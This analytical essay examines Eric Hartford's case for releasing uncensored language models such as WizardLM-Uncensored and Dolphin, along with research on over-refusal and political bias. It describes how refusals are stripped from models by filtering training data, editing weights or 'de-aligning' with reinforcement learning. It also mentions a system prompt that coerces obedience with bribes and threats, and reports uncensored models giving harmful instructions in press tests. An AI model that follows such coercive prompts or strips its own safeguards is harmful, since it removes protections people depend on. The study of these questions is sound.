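# Composable alignment: the argument for releasing language models with no built-in refusals

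## Where do a language model's refusals come from?

Composable alignment is a proposal about how to publish open language models, which anyone can download and run. Eric Hartford argued in *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 blog post, that a model with no refusals of its own should be available, so that whoever uses it can add the rules they want as a separate part. The post explains how he made his first such model, WizardLM-Uncensored. He later made a family of them called Dolphin.

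In this debate, alignment means the values and limits that training gives a model, including when it refuses. A refusal is any reply in which the model declines a request, whatever the reason. People who make models that refuse as little as possible call them uncensored. The deployer is the person or company that runs a model, for itself or as a service. Under Hartford's proposal, the deployer sets the limits that an AI company would otherwise have set in training. The main dispute is whether deployers actually do this, and understanding it requires knowing how refusals get into a model and where else a rule could go.

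### From pretrained model to instruct model

Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a pretrained model, which only continues text. If asked how to boil an egg, it may answer, or it may write four more cooking questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that early models of this kind had no explicit interface for following instructions.

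The best-known recipe for training a pretrained model to do what people ask comes from OpenAI, which applied it to GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model on them. Next, people judge the model's own answers, and the developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would like it. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to adjust the first model until its answers score well. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. It has the same architecture as GPT-3 but different weights. Further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned to do what people ask is an instruct model.

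The relevant open projects of early 2023 used only the first step, which requires an instruction dataset. This is a file in which each row pairs a request with an answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give each answer to its request, and similar answers to similar requests. If some rows pair a request with an apology and a statement that the assistant can't help, the model learns from them in the same way as from the other rows. According to Hartford, it learns how to refuse, when to refuse and what words to use.

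A model can learn to refuse from a small number of examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on different mixtures of 20,000 general examples and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which turn down a harmful request. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the model substantially safer with little drop in its scores on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the model started to reject harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. This is called over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the rules in force allow.

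Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied which part of the refusals in training data causes models to refuse harmless questions. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. Most refusals in such data open with a stock apology and then give a reason. After training on that format, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 complied with only 2 percent of harmful requests. But it also answered only 39 percent of the questions in XSTest, a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it would not explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the apology and kept the reason, the model answered 71 percent of those questions, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2 and 6 percent, depending on the test. They argue that the model ties the apology more to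 surface features of a request, such as the words "blow up", than to its meaning. The effect may differ in size in large commercial systems, since these models are small and a fifth of their training examples were about safety. Still, the experiment shows that a model closely follows the form of the refusals in its data. The open models of 2023 were trained on refusals that somebody else had produced.

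### Why the open models of 2023 refused as ChatGPT did

LLaMA gave outside developers a strong pretrained model, but they lacked an instruction dataset. Paying people to write tens of thousands of good answers is slow and expensive, so the developers got the answers from OpenAI's models.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, a project at Stanford, started from 175 requests and answers that people had written. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more and tuned a small LLaMA on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the work of a team from Berkeley and other universities, drew on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing site called ShareGPT. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, working mostly at Microsoft, had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's requests into harder ones over four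 rounds and then answer them. That gave them 250,000 examples, of which they trained on 70,000. (The model was already in use by May 2023; the 2024 date is that of the conference paper.)

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse questionable requests, so some of the answers in these files were refusals. An open model trained on the files could therefore learn OpenAI's rules without anyone deciding to copy them.

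For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT output. The models picked up very little of ChatGPT's knowledge. On a test of factual questions, a small LLaMA scored 17 before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 10 afterwards. They copied its style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 81 percent, close to the 83 percent for ChatGPT sampled a second time. The fine-tuned models also produced less toxic text on a standard test, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. That test scores toxicity and doesn't count refusals, so it supports Hartford's account of how refusals spread only indirectly. More directly, Bianchi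 and colleagues report that Vicuna refuses to answer a question about how to kill someone.

When a model is trained on another model's answers, how often it refuses depends on what those answers contain. Hartford's post attributes the alignment of Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM to training data generated by ChatGPT, but Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, a different OpenAI model. Taori and colleagues, who built Alpaca, said they had not designed adequate safety measures. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained only on general instruction data sometimes comply with unsafe requests, such as how to commit a crime.

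WizardLM's data did contain refusals, some of them silly. Hartford gives the example of a puzzle in which the assistant plays a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotations about success. The answer in the dataset is a refusal, on the grounds that an AI assistant can't help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage", even though the spying is fictional. A useful answer would have pointed out that five quotations supply only five of the thirteen letters needed. A model trained on enough examples like this one will refuse to write spy stories.

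Xu and colleagues caught some refusals with a filter they had built to remove rewritten requests that were too hard to answer. It discarded a request if ChatGPT's answer was shorter than 80 words and contained the word "sorry". The answer to the spy puzzle is 30 words long but doesn't contain that word, so the filter would have let it through.

### What Hartford removed

If refusals come from rows in a dataset, deleting those rows should prevent them. Hartford tried this with the WizardLM data. He removed as many refusals as he could identify, along with answers he considered biased, and then trained LLaMA on the rest, following the original WizardLM procedure as closely as he could. Somebody had already filtered Vicuna's conversations in the same way. According to QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, the finished model's page on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models), the aim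 was to produce a WizardLM without built-in alignment, so that alignment "of any sort" could be added separately.

Later that month the programmer Simon Willison compared the two files in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. The original had 70,000 rows and the filtered one had 54,974, so the filter had removed 15,026, a little over a fifth. In a random sample of the deleted rows, he soon found harmless ones. In one, the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text without supplying the text, and the reply apologised and asked for it. The filter deleted any row containing one of a list of fixed phrases, and an apology was enough. The 15,026 deletions are therefore a count of replies with certain wording, and Willison gives no figure for how many were real refusals.

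A phrase list also misses slanted answers that use none of the listed phrases, and refusals in unusual words. ChatGPT had written all 54,974 remaining answers, so the filtering removed most of the explicit refusals but left the rest of ChatGPT's way of answering in place.

A harsher way to make an uncensored model is to train it on harmful material so that it gets better at producing more. Hartford's method is milder, since he removed examples and added nothing harmful. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal uses of uncensored models, treats the two methods as separate types. Many later uncensored models were instead made by editing a finished model directly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces 54 percent of new uncensored models on Hugging Face in early 2026, excluding repackaged copies, to a single tool of this kind.

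### Where a rule can sit

All these methods act on refusals in the weights. As 10a Labs points out, they don't affect filters that run outside the model. A company that runs a homework helper for schoolchildren and wants it to avoid the subject of weapons could put that rule in any of the following parts of the deployed system.

| Place | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's own learned behaviour, including refusals | The developer who trains the model; after an open release, anyone who has a copy |
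| Adapter | A small set of extra trained weights that attaches to an unchanged model (LoRA is the common kind) | Whoever loads the model, who can also swap it or take it off |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every conversation | The deployer |
| Guard classifier | A separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those that break a policy | Whoever runs the service |
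| Application code | The ordinary software around the model, with for example an age check or a list of permitted subjects | The deployer's programmers |

Hartford proposes keeping refusals out of the first of these places and letting the deployer add them in the others. Anything the deployer adds for this purpose, including further training of the weights, is called an alignment layer. Some layers are much more robust than others, but the question of who controls them comes first.

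Control over a model's refusals depends on whether its weights are public. With a closed service such as ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the weights on its own computers and can run any filters it likes around them, and users can't remove any of it. A company that rents access to a closed model can write a system prompt and add its own classifier and code, but it can't remove the refusals the developer trained in. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls any row of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says of open models in general that people can use and modify them without the original developer's oversight or control. Somebody who runs such a model at home is both the deployer and the user, and any rule in the system is one they chose to add or chose not to remove.

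Alpaca's public demo was an early example of putting safeguards outside the model. Taori and colleagues had built few safeguards into Alpaca itself, so they added a content filter that used OpenAI's moderation service to catch harmful text. LMSYS did something similar for Vicuna's demo, checking what users typed in. Taori and colleagues acknowledged at the time that people could get around their filter once the weights were released, or by training their own model from the published recipe. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter.

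## What is the argument for releasing models without refusals?

Hartford published *Uncensored Models* on 15 May 2023, when he already had four uncensored models online. He makes his argument in a short passage before the training guide that takes up most of the post. The makers of Dolphin were still linking to the post from their model pages more than two years later.

Hartford begins by conceding that built-in alignment is good for general purposes and that OpenAI's is "actually pretty good". He thinks popular public chat services should resist dangerous questions, such as how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and he adds that refusals protect the company behind the service from political, legal and publicity trouble. He argues only that some models shouldn't have built-in alignment, and he gives four reasons.

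One argument is that people disagree about values. In his view, ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and leans liberal and progressive. Other countries have other cultures, and every country has factions, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have a model that suits them. He denies that there is one correct alignment, and says that even if there were, it wouldn't have to be OpenAI's.

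Refusals also get in the way of lawful work and play. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, and many aligned models won't help write them. Hartford defends erotic role-play as a legal use whatever anyone thinks of it. He also defends curiosity: wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one, and the knowledge isn't illegal. (He presents that last point as true in general, though countries differ on it.)

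The third reason is ownership. He controls when his toaster toasts, and he thinks he should also control whether a model running on his own computer answers him.

The last of the four reasons, which he covers in three sentences, gives composable alignment its name and is the only one about engineering. He writes that to build an alignment out of separable parts, "one must start with an unaligned instruct model", because otherwise there is nothing to build on.

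### Six premises

The post is a list of reasons, and Hartford doesn't say how they fit together. Combined with what he said later in interviews and on his model pages, they can be rebuilt as an argument with six premises:

1. People differ about values, and no single set of rules suits all of them.
2. Refusals fixed in a model's weights block some lawful uses.
3. A deployer can add rules later to a model that has none.
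4. A deployer can't build its own rules well on a model that already has somebody else's.
5. Deployers who serve the public will add rules.
6. Whoever uses the model answers for the result.

The conclusion is that it is right to publish an instruct model without refusals, for anyone to build on.

Premises 1 and 2 are objections to the usual arrangement, and by themselves they would support milder remedies. A Catholic charity and a birth-control clinic that want different rules could each have a model with its own refusals trained in. If a model won't write a murder scene, its developer could train it better. Kim and Kim got far fewer refusals of harmless questions just by rewriting the refusals in the training data. But better training only fixes over-refusal, so it doesn't help a user who wants erotic fiction from a company that has decided against it, and several of Hartford's examples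 are like that.

Premises 3 and 4 connect those complaints to the case for a model with no refusals at all. If premise 3 is true, leaving the rules out does no lasting damage, because a deployer can put them back. Premise 4 is the reason not to adjust an ordinary instruct model instead. A children's publisher can make a permissive model stricter by adding a rule, but a crime-fiction site will have a harder time making a strict model looser, since the refusals are in the weights. Hartford goes further than premise 4 and says one *must* start from an unaligned model. He gives no test or example to support this, and companies routinely add rules to models that already refuse some requests, so premise 4's weaker wording is the fairer one to test.

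Hartford didn't follow the rule himself. Later in May 2023 he released Samantha, a companion chatbot with firm limits. He had GPT-4 write about 6,000 training conversations, under instructions that Samantha would be friendly, even mildly flirty, but would not enter a romantic or sexual relationship with the user. He then trained LLaMA on them directly, so her limits are in the weights, with no uncensored instruct model underneath. He asked readers not to request an uncensored version, because "she's my daughter, man". Giving one character a few rules is a smaller job than setting policy for a general assistant. Still, he had no objection to building values into a model, and he did it without the uncensored instruct model he had just called necessary.

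Premise 5 appears nowhere in the post, but the concession makes it necessary. If public services should resist dangerous requests and the model they run doesn't, somebody has to add the resistance before the public arrives. Hartford has said who should add it, and he advises them to do so on his model pages, but he has never given evidence that they do. Premise 5 is a prediction about how strangers will behave, and it's the premise the argument depends on most, because without it the public gets the service that Hartford says it shouldn't have.

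Premise 6 comes from the last line of the post, which makes users responsible for whatever they do with the output, just as they are for what they do with a knife or a car. That responsibility covers the cases that premise 5 misses, but only after the harm is done.

### What the ownership reason can do without

Someone who runs a model on a laptop for private use can make a much shorter argument, based on the premise that people are entitled to full control of the software on their own computers. They don't need premise 1, that people disagree about values, because they would want their software to obey them even if everyone agreed. They don't need premise 2, that refusals block something worthwhile, because their complaint is about who decides. Premises 3 and 4 drop out because nobody is going to add a layer, and premise 5 drops out because there is no public to protect. The argument still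 needs premise 6, because it is hard to accept a claim to complete control of a tool from someone who won't answer for what they do with it.

That makes the ownership reason the strongest of the four, but it covers less. It doesn't apply to a company's customers, who don't own the computer the model runs on. It also supports a right to run such a model, but publishing one needs further justification. Most people can't train a model, so someone has to publish one for them to use. But anyone can download a file from Hugging Face, including a company that plans to offer the model to thousands of strangers. So even someone who publishes only for the benefit of home users depends on premise 5.

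### The first reactions

The argument began before the post, in early May, when a user opened a thread called *Legal issue(s)* on the Hugging Face page of one of the WizardLM-Uncensored models. The user complained about copyright. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers only, and other developers often got round this by publishing only deltas, the differences between their weights and Meta's, which are useless without LLaMA. Hartford had uploaded the full model. He replied that Meta would be sending takedown notices if it objected, but that he had meant to post deltas "out of respect, not legal obligation" and would fix it that day.

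Other users didn't believe the complaint was about copyright. One pointed out that dozens of similar LLaMA models were on the site and nobody had reported them, and concluded that the complainant disliked the removal of refusals. The same user accused the complainant of emailing personal threats to Hartford, citing another thread as evidence. Others turned to insults. A member of Hugging Face's staff closed the discussion because of the personal attacks and said the company was still looking into the original report.

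One part of the complaint led to a change. The page listed the model under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, although the underlying LLaMA weights came with restrictions. On 11 May, Ezi (2023) proposed in *update license* that the entry be changed to "other", and the page later showed this. Hartford also had admirers. Delcos (2023), in *You're doing gods work son*, suggested that he was "maybe even the best". None of these people discussed whether anyone would add alignment to the model afterwards.

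Two days after his post, Hartford published a reply that he had asked GPT-4 to write because, he said, his human opponents engaged in "shrill demagoguery". The reply includes some reasonable objections: a hate group is also an interest group, so it deserves a model if every interest group does; a model that complies more isn't necessarily more accurate; and a language model can affect a society in ways a toaster can't. Hartford then asked GPT-4 to defend his post, and it wrote that the police should deal with extremists and that the law should punish misuse without restricting the tool. He concluded that both sides had a point but that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct". Neither text discusses composability. Because GPT-4 wrote both to order, they aren't anyone's considered view, and the exchange mostly shows which objections Hartford was willing to publish.

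In July, Thompson (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that Hartford had started on WizardLM-Uncensored after Microsoft laid him off, impressed by ChatGPT but annoyed by its refusals. When the newspaper tested the model, it declined to explain how to build a bomb, but it offered several ways of hurting people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar requests. The refusal about the bomb shows that Hartford's filter had not removed all of the old behaviour.

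Hartford told the paper that nobody could stop such models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press or the car. People could at most have delayed those by a decade or two. He had made the same point in the post, linking to a leaked Google memo about the company's lack of an advantage over open models. This is a different kind of claim from the six premises, because something can be unstoppable and still be a bad idea. That others will do something is also a weak reason to do it oneself.

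Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that the concern was "completely legitimate", since these chatbots will say anything if left alone, and asked what a fitting solution would be in a society that prizes free speech. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of the volunteer project Open Assistant, expected some misuse but thought the benefits were greater. He argued that the harm of fake news comes from spreading it, so nobody would care if he kept 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive. Kilcher therefore wanted social media platforms to do the policing. Hartford leaves that job to whoever runs the model, and neither gives it to the person who trained the model.

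Open Assistant had also tried to do roughly what Hartford recommends. It released its chatbot in April and built a safety system for it, but according to Andreas Köpf, who led the team, early tests showed that the system blocked legitimate questions. By July a better version was still unfinished, and people were already using the chatbot. Some volunteers didn't want any limits. One wrote that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to, and said the example was deliberately offensive. One volunteer project may not be typical of deployers in general, but it shows that a willing deployer can still be late with its safety system, and that such a system can over-refuse just as trained-in refusals do.

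The only freedom at issue in Hartford's post is the owner's. The post compares the model to a toaster and doesn't give it any rights. Some commentators nevertheless took the argument to be about the model's rights. The day after the Times article appeared, *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023), a comment piece on the conservative American site Hot Air, found it bizarre that people were asking whether moderation violated a chatbot's freedom of speech.

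Hartford explained his argument most clearly later in 2023, in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, had paid for the computing behind the first Dolphin, though Hartford said it had no control over the project. "I do not oppose alignment," he told the reporter, but he thought it belonged with service providers and shouldn't be "baked into the instruction model". Planned Parenthood, Disney and a Catholic charity could then each have an AI that followed its own rules. He said the pretrained model already contained the information, and he was only separating alignment from instruction training so that whoever hosted the service could choose the alignment.

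In his May post, he argued that some models should come without alignment, which requires only that some people have a good use for them. Here he makes the broader claim that alignment doesn't belong in instruct models at all. If every developer followed this advice, each service's safety would depend on its host, and premise 5 would have to hold almost everywhere.

The reporter ran Dolphin on his own machine, with nothing added, and compared it with ChatGPT. Asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number, but it answered when he insisted. Asked to plan the rounding up of a minority, it argued against the idea, then offered some suggestions when pressed. ChatGPT declined both requests. The test shows what a person at home would get, but not what Disney's version would do, since Disney would have added rules first. 404 Media also had a more general concern, comparing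 open models to blueprints for 3D-printed guns, which society also hasn't worked out how to handle. But the article included a point in favour of openness from Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI datasets. She said that open datasets are bad, but that researchers can at least look inside them, which they can't do with OpenAI's.

By December, at least one account of Hartford's argument left out composability. The news site DailyAI reported on a new version of Dolphin and listed his reasons as cultural difference, the idea that a tool shouldn't tell its user what is right, and blocked uses such as fiction. It called his statement on responsibility "perhaps simplistically pragmatic" and said that bad actors now had an easy alternative to models with safeguards.

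### From a trained adapter to a paragraph of instructions

Premise 3 is about adding rules later, and Hartford has changed his mind about how to do it, or at least changed his advice. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, the page for the largest of the four models listed in the May post, repeats the hope that people will add alignment "of any sort" separately, and gives the example of "a RLHF LoRA". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, A and B, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are 16 numbers wide, they hold about 131,000 in total. Removing BA restores the original model, so a deployer can swap one set of rules for another.

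That fits the word "composable" very well, but a Catholic charity that wanted such an adapter would have to find people to judge answers by its own standards and then repeat the rest of OpenAI's procedure. Few charities could do this without hiring someone. Announcing Dolphin later in 2023, Hartford again described an uncensored model on which users could layer "your personalized alignment LoRA".

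The next version of the advice, in *Dolphin 2.1*, dropped the method. Hartford warned that the model would comply with any request, "even unethical ones", and advised readers to implement "your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". This is the closest his pages come to premise 5, and it rightly asks deployers to add alignment before they offer the model to users. But he doesn't say what the layer should be, and the model runs without one, so a deployer who skips the advice still gets a working chatbot.

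Hartford described Dolphin 2.5, the version that DailyAI covered, in a post published by his group, then called Cognitive Computations. He had found the model uncensored enough after training but wanted to push it further, so he wrote a system prompt that ordered it to obey every request, with a joke bribe and a joke threat. It worked so well that he told readers not to follow Dolphin's advice. He added that Dolphin 3.0 should "clarify the role of system prompts".

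Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury's page for the 2025 version, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, tells the deployer to use the system prompt to "set the tone and alignment" of the answers. The prompt can give the model a character, a mood or rules, and the model "will try its best to follow them". Without a system prompt, the model's default behavior may not be what the deployer wants. The page gives the example of a coding assistant that must answer in Go even when the user asks for Python.

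Aligning a model took a training project in 2023 but only a typed paragraph in 2025, which makes it much more plausible that deployers will do it. But the paragraph may be less effective. An adapter changes how the model computes its answers, while a system prompt is more text for the model to read and works only as well as the model follows it. Hartford and his colleagues promise only that the model will try to follow it. They also no longer advise anyone to add an alignment layer before opening the model to the public, and their example of a rule is about the product, not safety.

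### The case to businesses

On the Dolphin 3.0 page, Hartford and colleagues argue mainly from the needs of businesses that want to build AI into their products. They list four problems with the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that run these models control the system prompt, and changes to it can break a customer's software. They also control the version, and may alter it silently or retire a model that a business relies on. They set the same alignment for every application. They can see every query, and might use that data in ways the customer wouldn't like. With Dolphin, the "system owner" controls the system prompt, version, alignment and data.

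These are good reasons for a business to want open weights, but only one of them is a reason to want a model without refusals. When a company runs a model on its own computers, its queries stay private and the model changes only when the company changes it, whether or not the model refuses requests. Dolphin 3.0 is a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta publishes its own instruct version of that model, with refusals. A business that downloaded Meta's version would control the prompt, the version and the data. It would lack only control of the alignment, since it could add its own restrictions but couldn't easily remove Meta's.

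The complaint about alignment applies the first reason in the 2023 post to businesses. The post was about Democrats and Muslims, and Dolphin 3.0 is about applications that need different rules. The business version may be stronger, because a company can say exactly what its product should and shouldn't do, while members of a religion or party disagree. But the page ends by telling the reader that Dolphin "belongs to YOU" and is an extension of their will, which is the ownership reason again. Hartford had spoken to 404 Media about service providers that have a public to look after, but the page addresses a single owner who makes the rules and takes the responsibility, and it leaves out the owner's customers.

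Dolphin and Hartford's group, now called Quixi AI, now have separate pages on Hugging Face. Quixi AI directs visitors looking for Dolphin to an account called dphn. Quixi AI's core values include "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American right to bear arms that sums up the ownership reason. Hartford published posts in January and May 2026, one about training models on AMD's chips and the other about a programming language he is designing.

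The Dolphin team has kept Hartford's argument and applied it to a different kind of model. *Dolphin-X1-Trinity-Nano*, a copy of one of the team's recent pages hosted by the account Iambackup, repeats the case to businesses word for word and links to the 2023 post. The model starts from Arcee AI's Trinity Nano, which the team trained with reinforcement learning set up to "de-align models". Hartford avoided training refusals into his models in 2023, but here the team removes them from another company's model, which supplies the unaligned starting point that premise 4 calls for.

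The team's results are the percentage of questions that each model answered, but the page doesn't describe the questions. Their model answered 100 percent, Arcee's own preview of a Trinity model of the same size answered 77 percent, and GPT-5 answered about 11 percent. As Dolphin 3.0 did, the page recommends that deployers put their rules in the system prompt. But the system prompt the team wrote for this model is meant to make it "as uncensored as possible", and the page reports no test of whether the model will refuse a request when a deployer's system prompt tells it to.

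## Can a model be neutral about values?

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, that people disagree about values and no single set of rules suits them all. But Hartford's examples all call for models that have values. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model that suits them, and later he imagined separate versions for Disney, Planned Parenthood and a Catholic charity. Disagreement alone is therefore a reason to replace one company's rules with many sets of rules, rather than with none.

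### From many models to none

The argument for many models with different values supports releasing a model with no built-in rules only if two more claims hold. The first is that there are too many groups for each to train its own model, so they should share a starting point. The second is that, in fairness, the starting point should contain no rules, because any rule in it would be one group's rule imposed on the others.

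Researchers call this problem pluralistic alignment, and the idea doesn't include the fairness claim. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three things a pluralistic model could do. It could answer a disputed question by setting out the range of reasonable views, take up a perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as some population does. Taking up perspectives on request is close to what Hartford wants, but a model can do that and still keep a few limits whichever perspective it takes. For a model to set out the reasonable views, someone has to judge which views are reasonable.

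*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also practises law, surveyed thousands of uncensored models and found them worrying. One remedy he suggests is alignment that varies by community, or even by person, so that people who dislike the standard rules don't feel driven to a model with no rules. He accepts the argument's premise 1 but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

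The fairness claim also fails if there are rules that all the groups would have added anyway. Sokhansanj thinks there are, and gives two examples of values that people hold around the world: not telling anyone how to make illegal and dangerous substances, and not encouraging self-harm. He cites no survey, but Hartford supports this by conceding that public chat services should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. Suppose Disney, Planned Parenthood and the Catholic charity would all add a rule against helping people make methamphetamine. Leaving it out of the shared model would not accommodate any difference between them. Each would have to add the same rule, and any deployer who forgot would end up without it.

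Hartford's side can reply that people who agree on a rule may still disagree about where it applies. A novelist, a chemistry teacher and a nurse at a drug charity may all have good questions about methamphetamine, and a rule trained into the model applies to them all equally unless the model can tell them apart. Hartford's side can also object that a government or company writing a list of universal rules may be tempted to include rules that aren't universal.

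A few people also need a model without even the shared limits. According to *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a research project on models trained to comply with every request, such models are important for measuring dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, because ordinary models often refuse the test questions. This is a good reason for such models to exist, but it has nothing to do with disagreement about values, since the testers measure these abilities because they agree that they are dangerous. The testers also don't need the model to be on a public website.

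So the shared limits show that not every built-in rule favours one group over another, but they cover only a small part of what Hartford complained about. People disagree about murder scenes, erotic role-play and political slant, so rules about them could not go on a short list of universal limits.

### What is left after the refusals are gone

The fairness claim also assumes that a model without rules is possible. Hartford's users found that deleting refusals from the training data doesn't produce such a model.

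In December 2023, a reader commented on Hartford's post *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, which introduced Dolphin 2.5. As a test, the reader had asked the model how to kill someone and get away with it, and the model had declined to help with anything illegal. A reply, evidently from Hartford (it begins "I trained it" and links to his account), said that the training data had contained no refusals but the base model still had its opinions, so the reader had to use a system prompt. The reader had already used the one that threatens to harm kittens if the model disobeys.

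The base model here was Mixtral, a pretrained model from the company Mistral. Several pretrained models refuse some requests, even though they only continue text. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post, reports that pretrained models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, compared with 90 percent and 3 percent for the corresponding chat models. In a later paper, *SafeEvo* (2026), pretrained models refused between 15 and 48 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model.

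Some of this may come indirectly from OpenAI's rules, because recent pretrained models learn from web text that includes a lot of ChatGPT's output. Developers rarely publish exactly what text they used, so a follow-up test in the comments to *Base LLMs refuse too* used Pythia, whose training text is older than ChatGPT. Pythia still refused 13 percent of harmful requests, although it often produced nonsense. When the prompt described a conversation with an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were clumsy.

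That introduction contains no instruction to refuse. One commenter's explanation was that assistants commonly turn down harmful instructions, so a model that has learned to continue text will write an assistant that does too. If that is right, a deployer can't describe a polite assistant without bringing in some of what people already expect of one. This may also be part of why WizardLM-Uncensored wouldn't explain bomb-making to the New York Times.

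Refusal rates of 13 or even 48 percent do not make pretrained models safe. But the unaligned model that Hartford describes as a starting point already has some limits before anyone fine-tunes it, and they come from whatever text the developer happened to collect.

### Opinions in the answers

Values also appear in the answers a model does give. Hartford complained in 2023 that ChatGPT leaned liberal and progressive, and later measurements give his claim some support. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, to place three pretrained models and their instruct versions on the same scale as different groups of voters. The pretrained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 scored within about a point of people who support neither party, except that Llama was between weak and strong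 Democrats on the 2022 questions. All three instruct versions scored near strong Democrats on both the 2022 and 2024 questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that pretrained models scored around zero for political bias and instruct models scored further left.

A pretrained model can average near the centre without being neutral, so this result is weaker support than it looks for Hartford's view that the company's training adds the slant. Suppose a test has ten questions and scores each liberal answer as −1, each conservative answer as +1 and "no opinion" as 0. A model that gives five strongly liberal answers and five strongly conservative ones scores zero, even though it has an opinion on every question. A model that declines to take a side on any of them also scores zero. The pretrained models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* were closer to the first.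 They gave a nearly even mix of conservative and liberal positions, and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter.

Some pretrained models may have hardly any political opinion to measure. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave several models 1,222 yes-or-no items and measured the probability each model gave to "yes". For the pretrained Llama 70B, the average was 55 percent with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so it was close to evenly split on most items. The instruct version averaged 50 percent with a standard deviation of 41 points, so it usually favored one answer strongly. The pretrained version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 items, which can't be read as a political position. *Only a Little to the Left* has the same problem, since the pretrained models it tested gave poorer answers and their scores are very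 uncertain.

Neutrality in the everyday sense, declining to take a side, seems to come mostly from training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested three families of models on political posts by politicians and counted the neutral replies. The share of neutral replies rose from 3.1 percent in the pretrained model to 22.1 percent in the instruct version for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may be training their models to be more neutral. Anyone who wants a model that stays out of politics would therefore do better to start from one of these instruct models than from a pretrained one. Deleting refusals could even make a model less neutral, because a filter that searches for stock refusal phrases could easily delete a reply like "as an AI, I don't take sides."

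The text that models learn from isn't balanced either. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the training data of three open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. This imbalance doesn't determine how a model will answer a survey, since the pretrained models near the centre also learned from unbalanced text. But a developer who leaves the data alone still chooses which views appear most often in training.

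These scores apply only indirectly to an uncensored model, which is neither a pretrained model nor the developer's instruct version. WizardLM-Uncensored, for example, was trained on the ChatGPT answers that remained after Hartford filtered them with a list of phrases. Removing bias also requires deciding which answers are biased. A Republican and a Democrat filtering the same dataset by hand would probably remove different answers.

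The leanings themselves can also be overstated. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger instruct models tend towards the libertarian left on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, but warned against treating this as proof that every model has a stable ideology. In *Only a Little to the Left*, most of the instruct models got different bias scores on two questionnaires.

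One result from that paper does help Hartford. The instruct models stayed on their side of the political spectrum when the researchers changed the text before the questions to try to steer them. A conservative organisation might therefore fail to get a conservative chatbot just by instructing an ordinary instruct model, which would give it a real reason to want a different starting point. But it needs a model whose opinions change when it asks, and a model that refuses nothing can still have opinions that instructions don't change.

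### How far uncensored models comply

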